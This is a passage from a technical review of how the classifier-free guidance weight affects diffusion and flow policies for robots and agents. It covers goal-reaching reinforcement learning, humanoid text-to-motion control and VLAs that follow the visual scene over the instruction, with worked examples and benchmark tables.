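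In some experiments, keeping the observation brought no benefit. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) trained robot policies on data labeled as simulated or real. The label improved performance at s = 1, but amplifying it did not help further. In *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), a policy for picking up a cube was conditioned on a prediction of its next observation and kept the current observation in both passes. It did best at a weight of 1, with 96% success. In both cases, the plain conditional policy may already have used the extra input about as much as the task required.

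The Minecraft agents, by contrast, underused their goals when unguided, so even s = 7 may have been a moderate correction. An observation usually narrows down the next action far more than a goal does, so the ratios are more extreme when guidance is applied to observations, and the same weight has a much larger effect. The scoring was also more lenient in Minecraft, where an agent gets full credit for a log even if it chops the tree oddly, while a kitchen policy has to complete a whole chain of precise movements. Finally, the Minecraft agents choose their actions from a list, so those actions can't overshoot as a joint command can.

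These differences occur together, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much each one matters. A cleaner test would be to train one policy with the goal and the observation dropped independently, then raise the guidance weight on each in turn while measuring performance on the same tasks.

### Narrowing what guidance amplifies

One possible fix is to remove only part of the observation. *TAG* (Zhou et al., 2026) compares the robot's view with the same view after the target object is erased. Guidance then amplifies the object's influence rather than the influence of everything that distinguishes this scene from others. The rare-action problem could still arise, but only for actions that the object makes more likely.

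Guidance can also stop before the last denoising steps, as in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026). The reasoning is that if the policy has already learned an action that meets the condition, guidance only has to bring the sample close enough for ordinary denoising to reach that action. If it hasn't, late guidance can become very large and push the sample away from anything the policy has learned.

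Experiments in *SAIL* (2025), a system for running learned robot policies faster than the original demonstrations, point to the same limit. SAIL conditions the policy on planned future actions, which the next motion should continue smoothly. The guided motion followed the plan when it lay within the range of actions the policy would produce anyway, but the policy struggled to follow it when the researchers shifted it outside that range, in space or time.

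## Goal-reaching policies: the weight as a degree of optimisation

Recordings of behaviour usually contain poor choices as well as good ones, and a policy that imitates them reproduces both. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park et al., 2025) uses guidance to do better than the recordings. In its framework, CFGRL, the condition is either a goal or a label that marks good actions. A higher guidance weight makes the policy optimise more strongly for the goal or the reward.

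### Favouring better-than-average actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions. Call the result the reference policy, π̂(a | x), where x is the situation and a the action. Let Q(x, a) be the average future reward if the agent takes action a and then follows the reference policy, and let V(x) be the average of Q over the reference policy's own choices. The advantage of an action is

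Adv(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x).

It is positive for actions that are better than the reference policy's average action in that situation.

Frans and colleagues multiply the reference policy by a function f of the advantage, which is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. They call the result a product policy. With an exponent s, it is

π_s(a | x) ∝ π̂(a | x) × f(Adv(x, a))^s.

To sample from the product policy with guidance, they treat "this action is good" as an event o whose probability is proportional to f. By Bayes' rule, that probability is also proportional to the implicit classifier π̂(a | x, o) / π̂(a | x). The product policy is therefore a tilted distribution, and one network trained with condition dropout provides both π̂(a | x, o) and π̂(a | x).

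The main theorem is that the product policy earns at least as much reward as the reference policy. For a fixed x, the average of Q under the product policy is E[Q f^s] / E[f^s], with both averages taken over the reference policy's actions. Now draw two actions y and z independently from the reference policy. Since Q and f^s rise together,

[Q(y) − Q(z)] × [f^s(y) − f^s(z)] ≥ 0.

Averaging this over all pairs gives E[Q f^s] ≥ E[Q] E[f^s], so the average of Q under the product policy is at least V(x). So taking one action from the product policy and then returning to the reference policy is no worse than following the reference policy throughout. This holds in every situation, so the agent can replace the second action in the same way, then the third, and so on.

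The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the product policy. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are idealised. Learned value estimates contain errors, and for continuous actions the guided sampler does not in general produce the tilted distribution.

### Why a higher weight can still do worse

The theorem compares each weight with s = 0. In one version of the paper, Frans and colleagues also state that a higher exponent always improves on a lower one. That is true when the agent makes a single decision, but it can fail when the agent makes several.

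Suppose a robot has to reach an exit. At the first junction, the left corridor leads to the exit 60% of the time, whatever the robot does next. The right corridor leads to a second junction, where one passage leads to the exit 80% of the time and the other 20%. The recorded robots took each option equally often at both junctions, so those that went right succeeded half the time. The table uses f = Q, the probability of success if the robot continues as the recorded robots did.

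| s | Goes left at first junction | Takes better passage at second | Reaches exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 59% | 94% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 63% | 98% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 71% | 100% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 100% | 62.8% |

Success peaks near s = 2.6 and then declines towards 60%. The best plan, going right and taking the better passage, succeeds 80% of the time. A high weight moves the policy away from that plan because Q for the right corridor reflects how the recorded robots fared there, and half of them took the worse passage. The success rate never drops below the reference policy's 55%, as the theorem requires.

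The proof in the later version covers only the comparison with the reference policy. In the acknowledgements, Frans and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out an issue with a theorem in a previous draft. They also describe guidance on a goal as one step of policy improvement, whereas finding the best policy generally takes many. Each further step would require estimating Q again for the improved policy, which raising the weight does not do.

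### The weight as an inverse penalty

Reinforcement learning often improves a policy cautiously, by rewarding good actions and penalising departures from a reference policy. At each x, one version of this maximises

average of Adv(x, a) − β × KL(π, π̂),

where the KL divergence is the average of log [π(a | x) / π̂(a | x)] over the new policy's actions. The whole expression equals −β times the average of

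log [ π(a | x) / ( π̂(a | x) exp(Adv(x, a) / β) ) ].

The objective is greatest when π is proportional to the denominator, which is the product policy with f = exp and s = 1/β. Doubling the guidance weight therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. Developers normally fix β before training, but they can choose a guidance weight afterwards.

The same algebra applies to any condition. The tilted distribution with weight s maximises the average of log r, minus 1/s times the KL divergence from the unconditional model, where r is the implicit classifier. In the ideal case, the weight is therefore always the inverse of the penalty on departing from the unconditional model. But the distribution maximises evidence for the condition, which may not be what the user wants.

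For goals, the two come close to coinciding. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning uses a later situation g from the same recording as the goal, much as STEVE-1 did. Bayes' rule then gives

π(a | x, g) = π̂(a | x) × p(g | x, a) / p(g | x),

where p(g | x, a) is the probability that a future situation drawn in this way is g. That probability also serves as Q for the task of reaching g. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy is therefore already a product policy with s = 1, and guidance can raise the exponent without a learned value function.

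### Results on 24 goal-reaching tasks

Frans and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a set of simulated mazes, object-moving tasks and puzzles. The policy received the simulator's state directly in 17 tasks and images in seven. They trained each policy eight times on the state-based tasks and four times on the image-based ones, and used s = 3 for every task. They also trained two-level policies, in which an upper level proposes an intermediate goal and a lower level tries to reach it, and applied guidance at both levels.

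Averaging their success rates over tasks gives the following figures.

| Tasks | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 state-based | 2.7% | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| 7 image-based | 2.3% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| 17 state-based, two-level policy | – | 27.9% | 40.6% |

Supplying the goal affected the one-level policies more than amplifying it did. Guidance added more to the two-level policies, although the experiment does not show which level was responsible. On individual tasks, the effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss. The ranges in the next table are standard deviations across training runs.

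| Task | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 10 |
| visual-cube-single | 13 ± 7 | 37 ± 9 |
| humanoidmaze-medium, two-level | 23 ± 4 | 64 ± 10 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 46 ± 4 | 41 ± 8 |
| visual-cube-double | 10 ± 4 | 7 ± 5 |
| pointmaze-large, two-level | 75 ± 6 | 57 ± 8 |

For one-level policies, success rose on 17 of the 24 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. Some of the increases were only a point or two, and the losses on pointmaze-teleport and visual-cube-double could be due to chance. The two-level policy's 18-point loss on pointmaze-large is too large to be chance. The one-level policy's success rate rose from 74% to 77% in the same maze, so the loss must be related to the use of two levels. Guidance may have made the upper level propose intermediate goals that the lower level could not reliably reach.

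Frans and colleagues varied the weight on the 17 state-based tasks. Success generally rose as the weight increased, but sometimes fell beyond a certain point. They think it fell because the policy had moved too far from the recorded behaviour. The two-junction example suggests another possible reason, which would apply even if the networks were perfect.

They also compared one shared network with separate networks for the conditional and unconditional policies. The shared network generally performed better and degraded less at high weights, perhaps because the errors in its two predictions partly cancel.

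### A label that should make the weight irrelevant

For tasks with a general reward instead of a goal, Frans and colleagues first trained a value function on the recordings. They labelled each action o = 1 if its estimated advantage was at least zero and o = 0 otherwise, then applied guidance to the label.

The closest existing method, advantage-weighted regression, trains a policy to copy the recorded actions but weights each example by exp(Adv / β), so a few examples with very large weights can dominate each training step. CFGRL weights all examples equally in training and applies the preference for good actions only during sampling.

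The researchers compared CFGRL with this and other methods on nine OGBench tasks and eight robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, using the same value function for all the methods. CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average on 13 of the 17 tasks. Each average covers only four training runs, and on some tasks the results varied widely. On pointmaze-large, CFGRL averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 43 points.

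They chose the weight separately for each task from 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. An earlier version of the paper lists the choices for the nine OGBench tasks. The best weight was 1 on three tasks and 3 on another three. Because 3 was the highest value they tried, a higher weight might have done better on those last three tasks. In other experiments, performance rose with the weight up to a point and then collapsed.

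In theory, none of these choices should have mattered. With a yes-or-no label, f is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and raising either value to a positive power leaves it unchanged. The ideal policy at every weight above 0 is therefore the reference policy with the worse-than-average actions removed.

The most likely explanation is the same as for classes that do not overlap, where Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge farthest from the other class. Suppose a car's recorded steering angles range from 0 to 25 degrees, every angle above 5 is better than average, and 15 is the best. At any weight, the ideal policy draws angles from the whole range between 5 and 25, but a real sampler with a high weight would produce angles close to 25. This helps if actions keep getting better with distance from the bad ones, but does harm if the best action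 is moderate.

Network errors may also contribute. A trained network usually blurs the boundary between good and bad actions, so its implicit classifier rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A higher weight then suppresses actions near the boundary. Repeating the experiment with a policy that picks from a list would help separate the two explanations. Such a policy follows the exact tilt of its own predictions, leaving only the network's errors.

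### Following a goal and pursuing a reward

When a policy is conditioned on a goal, the user can name a different goal and the policy should pursue that one instead. A higher weight strengthens the policy's response to the named goal, so it gives the user control in the ordinary sense. If the condition is an optimality label, the user has nothing to specify, and the weight determines how strongly the policy optimises a reward that the developers chose before training.

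Guiding a policy more strongly towards high reward can make it follow instructions less closely. Suppose a laundry robot earns reward for finishing quickly, and its user asks it to fold a delicate shirt slowly. If guidance drops only the optimality label from one of its two passes, the user's instruction is present in both, so guidance does not amplify it. Raising the weight then makes the robot work faster, so it may follow the instruction less closely.

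Goal-reaching tasks don't separate following the instruction from earning the reward, because reaching the goal does both. Recording where the unsuccessful agents ended up would at least distinguish agents that headed for the wrong place from those that lacked the skill to reach the goal they were heading for.

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, used guidance for both purposes. Their Decision Diffuser generates a sequence of future states, and a second network predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next. The agent takes that action and plans again. The condition can be a return, a constraint or a skill.

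One test measured adherence directly, without using a reward. The model was trained on a four-legged robot's separate gaits, and a classifier identified the gait at each moment. The classifier recognised bounding 98.2% of the time when the model was asked for bounding, and pacing 97.7% of the time when it was asked for pacing.

To combine several conditions c₁, c₂ and so on, they add the differences:

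guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + s × Σᵢ [ε(z, cᵢ) − ε(z, ∅)].

Combining conditions this way assumes that they are independent given the plan. When the robot was asked to bound and pace together, it switched between the two, spending about 60% of the time in one gait and 39% in the other. In a block-stacking task, the model had trained only on examples that each satisfied one constraint, such as block A being higher than block B. It succeeded in 60.4% of trials with one constraint and 63.8% with several.

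### Asking for a high return

When the condition is a return, a user can ask for more reward by raising the weight or by naming a higher return. Ajay and colleagues scaled the returns in their data to between 0 and 1 and always asked for a return of 1.

The Gaussian model from earlier shows how the two settings interact. Let c be the return and x a number that describes the agent's behaviour. The same joint distribution arises if the return is x/2 on average plus luck with variance 1/2. Some recordings with a return of 1 were merely lucky, so at s = 1 an agent asked for a return of 1 gets only 0.5 on average. Under the tilted distribution, an agent asked for a return of t gets

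t × s / (1 + s)

on average. At s = 3, asking for 1 yields 0.75. Asking for 1.5 at s = 1 also yields 0.75, but the behaviour x has a variance of 1 instead of 0.5. Naming a higher return thus preserves more variety in this model. It also takes the network beyond its training data if no recording achieved such a return.

*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) tuned both settings for each task, trying guidance strengths w from 1 to 6 (equal to s if w multiplies the whole difference) and target returns from 0.5 to 1.5, some of them higher than any return in the data. It also tested generating several plans and selecting one, which needs neither setting but takes more computation at every decision.

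The main experiments with Decision Diffuser do not vary the weight, but they compare classifier-free guidance on the return with Diffuser, an earlier planner that follows the gradient of a separate reward model. Changing only the guidance method raised the score on two of three datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from 107.6 to 111.3 and from 58.5 to 66.3, but lowered it on the third from 96.8 to 76.5. The full Decision Diffuser, which plans only states and infers the actions, scored 111.8, 79.3 and 100 on these datasets, in the same order. Much of its advantage over Diffuser on these tasks therefore came from something other than the guidance method.

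Ajay and colleagues also reduced the random noise added at each sampling step, which they call low-temperature sampling. This makes plans less varied even at s = 1, so if their agent's plans lose variety, the weight may not be the cause.

### Moving the threshold instead

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied the same theory to real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They trained a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in a loop:

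1. Run the robot, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let a person take over to correct some mistakes.
2. Train a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
3. Compute the advantage of each recorded action and mark it positive if it exceeds a threshold for that task. Mark every human correction positive.
4. Fine-tune the policy with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra text input, and leave that input out of some examples.

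Leaving out the label makes guidance possible, and their β is the same as s. But they evaluate the robot at s = 1 by default and adjust the threshold instead. They warn that high weights can push actions "to the corners of" the range the policy has learned, which leads to aggressive movements. The model also writes a short description of the next subtask first, such as picking up a cup, and guidance on the continuous actions would not change that text.

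Raising the threshold makes the policy more selective without extrapolating, because at s = 1 the policy imitates recorded actions above the threshold. If the advantages in the data follow N(0, 1), actions above a threshold of 0 have an average advantage of 0.80, and those above a threshold of 1 have an average of 1.53. However, only 16% of the data lies above the higher threshold, and the developers have to fix the threshold before training.

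On some of the hardest tasks, the training loop more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The default weight was 1, so a policy can evidently gain a great deal from an optimality label without amplifying it. The robot also learned from new experience and human corrections, so these gains do not establish that the threshold works better than a higher weight. *DistAL* (2026), which fine-tunes a VLA on a similar label, uses a weight above 1.

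In both systems, the weight could matter even in theory. They calculate the advantage partly from what happened after the action, so by chance, the same action can get a positive label in one recording and a negative label in another. The probability of a positive label then lies strictly between 0 and 1, and raising it to a higher power changes the ideal policy.

### Guidance while the agent is still learning

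Qi and colleagues trained agents to pursue reward without a goal, and guidance dropped the observed state. They started from PPO, a standard algorithm that lets an agent act and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. In their more successful version, the agent acts with guidance at s = 1.1 throughout training and never drops the state. An action that turns out well then becomes more likely under the conditional policy and less likely under the unconditional one, which in effect learns what to avoid.

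Guidance helped most early in training. In CartPole, a weight of 20 added 121 points after 100,000 steps but only 27 after 500,000, when the agent already scored 473 out of 500 at s = 1. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the same weight raised the score from −112 to −83 after 100,000 steps and made no difference after 500,000. In these simple tasks, a high weight mostly sped up improvement that would have come with further training anyway.

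For tasks with continuous actions, the next table adds an agent trained by ordinary PPO. This is a fairer baseline than the new agent at s = 1, because training with guidance can leave the conditional policy weaker when it acts alone. All scores are averages after a million steps.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | s = 1 | Best weight tested | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,847 | 2,220 | 2,257 (s = 1.05) | 1,650 |
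| Hopper | 2,143 | 1,604 | 2,162 (s = 1.3) | 1,975 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 614 | 677 (s = 1.05) | 512 |
| InvertedPendulum | 865 | 836 | 995 (s = 1.5) | 995 |
| Pusher | −55.8 | −48.1 | −48.1 (s = 1) | −55.3 |
| Walker2d | 3,056 | 2,296 | 3,509 (s = 1.2) | 2,254 |

The best weight beat ordinary PPO on every task, but choosing that weight after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favour of guidance. The 95% intervals are also wide. On Walker2d, they are about ±950 for ordinary PPO and ±690 for the best weight. At s = 1.5, five of the six agents scored below either their own result at s = 1 or ordinary PPO.

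CartPole probably tolerated a weight of 20 because actions chosen from a list cannot overshoot. For continuous actions, Qi and colleagues use two Gaussian policies with the same variance, one with mean m (given the state) and one with mean u (without it). The guided policy keeps that variance and has the mean u + s × (m − u), where s is the weight, so a higher weight exaggerates each movement without making the agent less random. In a walking robot, a weight of 20 would multiply the distance between each joint's mean command and u by 20.

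## Humanoid motion from text: matching the command against staying stable

A walking robot that exaggerates its movements can fall, and a simulator can detect every fall. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that turns written commands into whole-body movements of a humanoid robot. They separately measured how the guidance weight affects falls and how it affects the match between movement and command.

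### From a command to 29 joints

The robot is the Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The policy receives the command and ten seconds of data on the robot's joint angles, speeds and orientation. It outputs target joint positions 50 times a second.

The training data began as 12,422 clips of human motion capture, each with three or four written descriptions. A separate controller imitated each clip 20 times in a simulator, which varied the friction and the robot's centre of mass and pushed the robot at random. Wang and colleagues kept only the successful runs, about 200,000 in all. They trained the policy to reproduce the actions in these runs and masked the command with probability 0.1.

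The policy is a flow model, and it applies guidance as follows:

1. Start with random numbers in the shape of the next 50 actions, which is one second of movement.
2. Run the network with the command and the robot's recent states, then again with the command masked and the states unchanged.
3. Combine the two predicted velocities with the weight w, which is the same as s.
4. Move the numbers a tenth of the way along the guided velocity, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten such moves have produced a sequence of actions.
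5. Carry out the first five actions, which takes a tenth of a second, then plan again from the robot's new state.

Both passes include the robot's state, so guidance amplifies only what the command adds to it.

### Matching the command and staying upright

To measure how closely the policy follows commands, Wang and colleagues trained another network to place commands and robot movements in a common space, with matching pairs close together. For each command, the test ranks 32 movements, including the policy's attempt, by their similarity to the command. R@1 is the share of commands for which the policy's attempt ranks first. Guessing would give 0.03, and the controller's imitations of the original human motions scored 0.969.

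Success measures competence, and an episode succeeds if the robot stays upright until time runs out or the network signals that the command is complete.

In simulation, raising the weight from s = 1 to s = 5 improved R@1 but lowered the success rate. The team chose s = 2 as a compromise for their main experiments, where R@1 was 0.582 and the success rate was 99.45% on test-set commands.

Even a small drop from that success rate would matter. If falls are independent, a robot with a 99.45% success rate has a 58% chance of carrying out 100 commands in a row without falling, compared with 13% for a robot with a 98% success rate.

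A robot can succeed by this definition without following the command. In one experiment, the policy received only the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's states. It succeeded in 99.50% of episodes, but R@1 was only 0.153, partly because the policy often ended the command too early. Wang and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the policy's actions. When they left out either of its two task rewards, the robot learned to avoid falling by standing still, which raised success from 99.11% to at least 99.78% but lowered R@1 from 0.392 to 0.255 or lower.

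R@1 has a different weakness because it measures how easily a network can match a movement to its command, and guidance favours movements that are easy to match. If the command is a small hop, a higher jump may be easier to distinguish from the other 31 movements, although it follows the command less exactly. The rise in R@1 shows that the command had more influence on the movement, but part of the rise may come from exaggeration.

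### Text-to-motion models without physics

Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the robot's movements vary for the same command, though researchers who generate motion for animation often do. These animation models produce a moving skeleton with no simulated gravity, so the figure can't fall, however implausible its movement.

*Human Motion Diffusion Model* (Tevet, Raab and colleagues, 2022) introduced MDM, which is trained with the text removed from 10% of examples. MDM predicts the clean motion instead of the noise, but the guidance weight s has the same meaning as before, as it does in flow models.

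Tevet and colleagues measured realism by FID, computed from motion features, and text match by R-precision. *LUMA* (2025) describes the usual form of R-precision, in which a network ranks the true description of a motion against 31 others. Tevet and colleagues found the best balance around s = 2.5, and *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) still runs MDM at that weight. *FlowMotion* (2025) tested scales from 0.5 to 5 and also settled on 2.5, where its motions had a jitter near 40, compared with 47 for real motion.

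This field has two standard measures of variety. "Diversity" is the average distance between random pairs of generated motions, usually for different prompts. "MultiModality" is the average distance between motions for the same prompt, so it corresponds to diversity as defined earlier in this report. *MotionGPT3* (2025), which adds motion to the language model GPT-2, reports both measures over a wide range of weights. The table treats the paper's weight, ω, as s.

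| s | R@1 | FID | Variety across prompts | Variety for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.143 | 10.09 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.123 | 10.01 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.103 | 9.93 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.094 | 9.91 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.547 | 0.096 | 9.90 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.546 | 0.109 | 9.87 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 0.533 | 0.134 | 9.83 | 1.39 |
| Real motion | 0.519 | – | 9.94 | – |

Raising the guidance weight s from 1 to 2 cuts the variety for one prompt by 23%, while the variety across prompts falls by less than 1%. Measuring only the variety across prompts would therefore miss most of the loss. R@1 improves only in this step, and the gain is gone by s = 20. The variety for one prompt recovers slightly at very high weights, but R@1 and FID worsen there, so the extra variety may come from distorted motions.

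FID improves up to s = 5, whereas Ho and Salimans's image models reached their best FID with much weaker guidance. Moderate guidance therefore made these motions more realistic as a group, even though each prompt produced fewer kinds of motion.

The small gain in R@1 is hard to interpret because even the unguided model scores higher than real motion. *MotionGPT3* cautions that differences between methods may mean little at that level. SENTINEL's R@1 uses a different network, on which the reference movements score 0.969, so that test could show a larger improvement.

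Other motion models show a similar pattern, although their papers may not all define the guidance weight in the same way. In *DiMo* (2026), which generates motion as a series of discrete tokens, R@1 rose from 0.520 to 0.528 between weights of 2 and 3, then levelled off. FID was best at 3 (0.050) and had worsened to 0.112 by 6. In *Think Before You Move* (2025), the best weight was 5 for a model with continuous motion data and 2 for one with discrete tokens. The paper suggests that discrete models are more sensitive to guidance, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in other ways.

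*Reconstruction-Anchored Diffusion Model for Text-to-Motion Generation* (2026) uses two kinds of guidance. Classifier-free guidance mainly improved how well motions matched the text, while a separate term based on reconstruction error mainly improved realism. A developer can therefore make motions more realistic without relying on the text weight.

Some models accept a path or key poses as well as text. *MotionMaestro* (2026) removes only the text from the unconditional pass, so the guidance weight has no effect on tasks without a caption.

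### Why exaggerated actions make a robot fall

A generated motion can match its text well and still be impossible for a robot to perform. Wang and colleagues gave MDM the prompt "jumps up in a tight twirl" and had their controller reproduce the result on the simulated G1. MDM's fast, wide spin fitted the prompt, but the robot lost its balance and fell. SENTINEL, which had learned from movements the robot had performed, produced a more moderate twirl. Over the whole test, SENTINEL succeeded in 99.45% of episodes, compared with 94.94% for MDM with the controller.

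Guidance can push a policy into movements it did not learn. Each action sets a target angle for every joint, and the motor's torque is proportional to the gap between the target and the current angle, minus some damping. Suppose a knee is at 0.2 radians, where the unconditional policy would leave it, and the command calls for 0.5. If guidance extrapolates the target linearly, it becomes 0.8 at s = 2 and 1.7 at s = 5. At s = 5, the initial torque is five times as large as without guidance, and the training data may contain no such movement in that posture. Overshoot can make a humanoid lose its balance, whereas it oversaturates the colours in an image and makes a robot arm on a fixed base less accurate.

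Errors can also build up from one action to the next, as they may have in the kitchen task. Guidance can turn two stable policies into an unstable one. Suppose a robot's lean away from its intended posture grows by 10% every tenth of a second unless the policy corrects it. Without a command, the policy removes 30% of the current lean in each interval, which multiplies the lean by 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. With the command "reach forward", it removes only 20%, which multiplies the lean by 0.9. Either policy alone would bring the robot back to its intended posture.

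If guidance extrapolates the correction linearly, it multiplies the lean by 0.8 + 0.1s in each interval. The last column shows how a one-degree lean changes.

| s | Lean multiplied by | Lean after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1° |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0° |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6.7° |
| 4 | 1.2 | 38° |

Keeping the robot's state in both passes doesn't prevent a high guidance weight from making the robot undercorrect, because the command changes how the policy responds to that state. When a command requires stronger corrections than usual, a high weight can instead make the robot overcorrect and sway.

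The training data make a large lean harder to recover from. The random pushes taught the policy some recoveries, but Wang and colleagues discarded the unsuccessful runs. The policy therefore saw few of the postures that lead to a fall and probably predicts poorly in them.

Other experiments in the paper show how much the robot depends on frequent correction. When it carried out ten actions instead of five before replanning, failures rose from 0.55% to 1.55% of episodes and R@1 fell from 0.582 to 0.490. Adding random pushes and changes in friction raised failures to 4.56%. The small correcting network, which acts at every step, reduced them to 0.89%. It might also make higher guidance weights safer, but its training rewards it for following the policy's predicted joint positions, so it would also steer the robot toward an exaggerated movement.

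### Rescaling the guided prediction

*Habilis-β* limits this exaggeration by rescaling the guided prediction to the size of the conditional one. Let v_c be the conditional velocity and v_g the guided one. At each sampling step, the policy uses

v_g × |v_c| / |v_g|

in place of v_g, where the bars denote the length of a vector. The developers took the method from earlier work on image diffusion.

Suppose each prediction has two numbers, the first for a movement that keeps the robot balanced and the second for a movement that carries out the command. The unconditional prediction is (3, 0), the conditional one is (3, 4), and the weight is s = 3.

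| Prediction | Balance | Commanded movement | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0° |
| Conditional | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 53° |
| Guided, s = 3 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 76° |
| Guided and rescaled | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 76° |

Guidance rotates the vector from 53° to 76° and makes it two and a half times as long. Rescaling removes the extra length but keeps the new direction.

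Rescaling can weaken the movements that the robot needs whatever the command, as the balance column shows. Both original predictions include a balancing movement of 3. Ordinary guidance leaves it at 3, but rescaling cuts it to 1.2. As the weight rises further, the rescaled balancing movement shrinks towards zero and the commanded one approaches 5. In a real policy, the formula applies to the velocity that turns noise into a whole sequence of actions, so it limits the robot's final movements only indirectly, and this side effect may be smaller or larger than in the example.

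*Habilis-β* reports no comparison with rescaling switched off, so the benefit of rescaling is unmeasured. The developers tested the complete system in hour-long runs, including one in which a humanoid packed objects into boxes on a moving conveyor. It completed 124 tasks an hour and ran for an average of 137 seconds between human interventions. The strongest competing model, trained on similar data, completed 79 tasks an hour and averaged 95 seconds between interventions. The systems differed in too many ways to attribute any of the improvement to guidance.

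The paper also describes the guidance weight as a way to trade reliability for speed, because strong guidance often makes the robot move faster. Its evidence for that trade-off comes from changing the training data rather than the weight. Shortening the slow parts of the demonstrations raised output in simulation from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and reduced the average time between interventions from 72 to 39 seconds.

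The developers report that the best weight varied between tasks, and that some tasks went best with guidance off. They point to the difficulty of learning a good unconditional model from the small datasets in robotics. Rescaling can't solve that problem, because a poor unconditional prediction turns the guided velocity in the wrong direction, and rescaling preserves that direction.

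## Robot arms that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Guidance on a robot can also fail because the conditional prediction barely depends on the instruction. Many VLAs for robot arms carry out the task that was usually paired with a scene in training, even when the user asks for something else. Researchers call this a vision shortcut.

### Inferring the task from the image

The shortcut comes from the way people collect robot data. An operator sets up a scene and repeats the same task in it many times, so a cabinet in view almost always goes with "open the cabinet". Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a bound on what a policy can learn from language in such data. With v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action,

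I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If the image determines the instruction, both are zero, and a policy that ignores language predicts the recorded actions as well as one that uses it. Suppose a scene has 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others. The right side is then 0.37 nats, compared with 1.10 if the three tasks were equally common.

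In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well robots perform tasks from the image alone. They removed the instruction from three vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs its actions directly, while the other two, π0 and π0.5, are flow models.

| Model | Success with instruction | Success without | Without, LIBERO-Goal only |
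|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that picked a task at random would succeed at most 10% of the time. In the other suites, a robot can usually identify the task from the scene without using the instruction.

These models were trained with instructions, so an empty instruction was unfamiliar and may have lowered their success rates. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on images alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. It scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on three LIBERO suites but only 9.8% on a fourth, LIBERO-Goal, where the model with instructions reached 97.4%.

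If models can score high on a benchmark without language, the benchmark doesn't require language, but a model trained with instructions may still use them. No model could score 97% on LIBERO-Goal without using them. The same network can apparently depend on the instruction in a scene where training made it necessary and make little use of it where training did not.

### When the image and the instruction disagree

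A sharper test changes only the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA on short movements in a single direction, such as lowering an object. They then ran 100 cases with each kind of image, keeping the instruction and the robot's joint readings the same.

| Image | Moved in the commanded direction | Similarity to the correct direction (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
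| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

Chance is 50%, so a conflicting image made the arm go the wrong way more often than the right way. With a matching image, the policy appeared to follow instructions almost perfectly, although the image mostly determined where the arm went. The test is somewhat harsh, because a substituted image can contradict the joint readings, which never happens in training. It also covers only one model, trained specially for the purpose.

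### Scoring the target and the task separately

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that tests robots on unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes. Each of its 50 tasks is possible in a LIBERO scene, but the robot's training included few or no demonstrations of the task in that scene. Some tasks involve objects that were only part of the background during training, some take several steps, and some use objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

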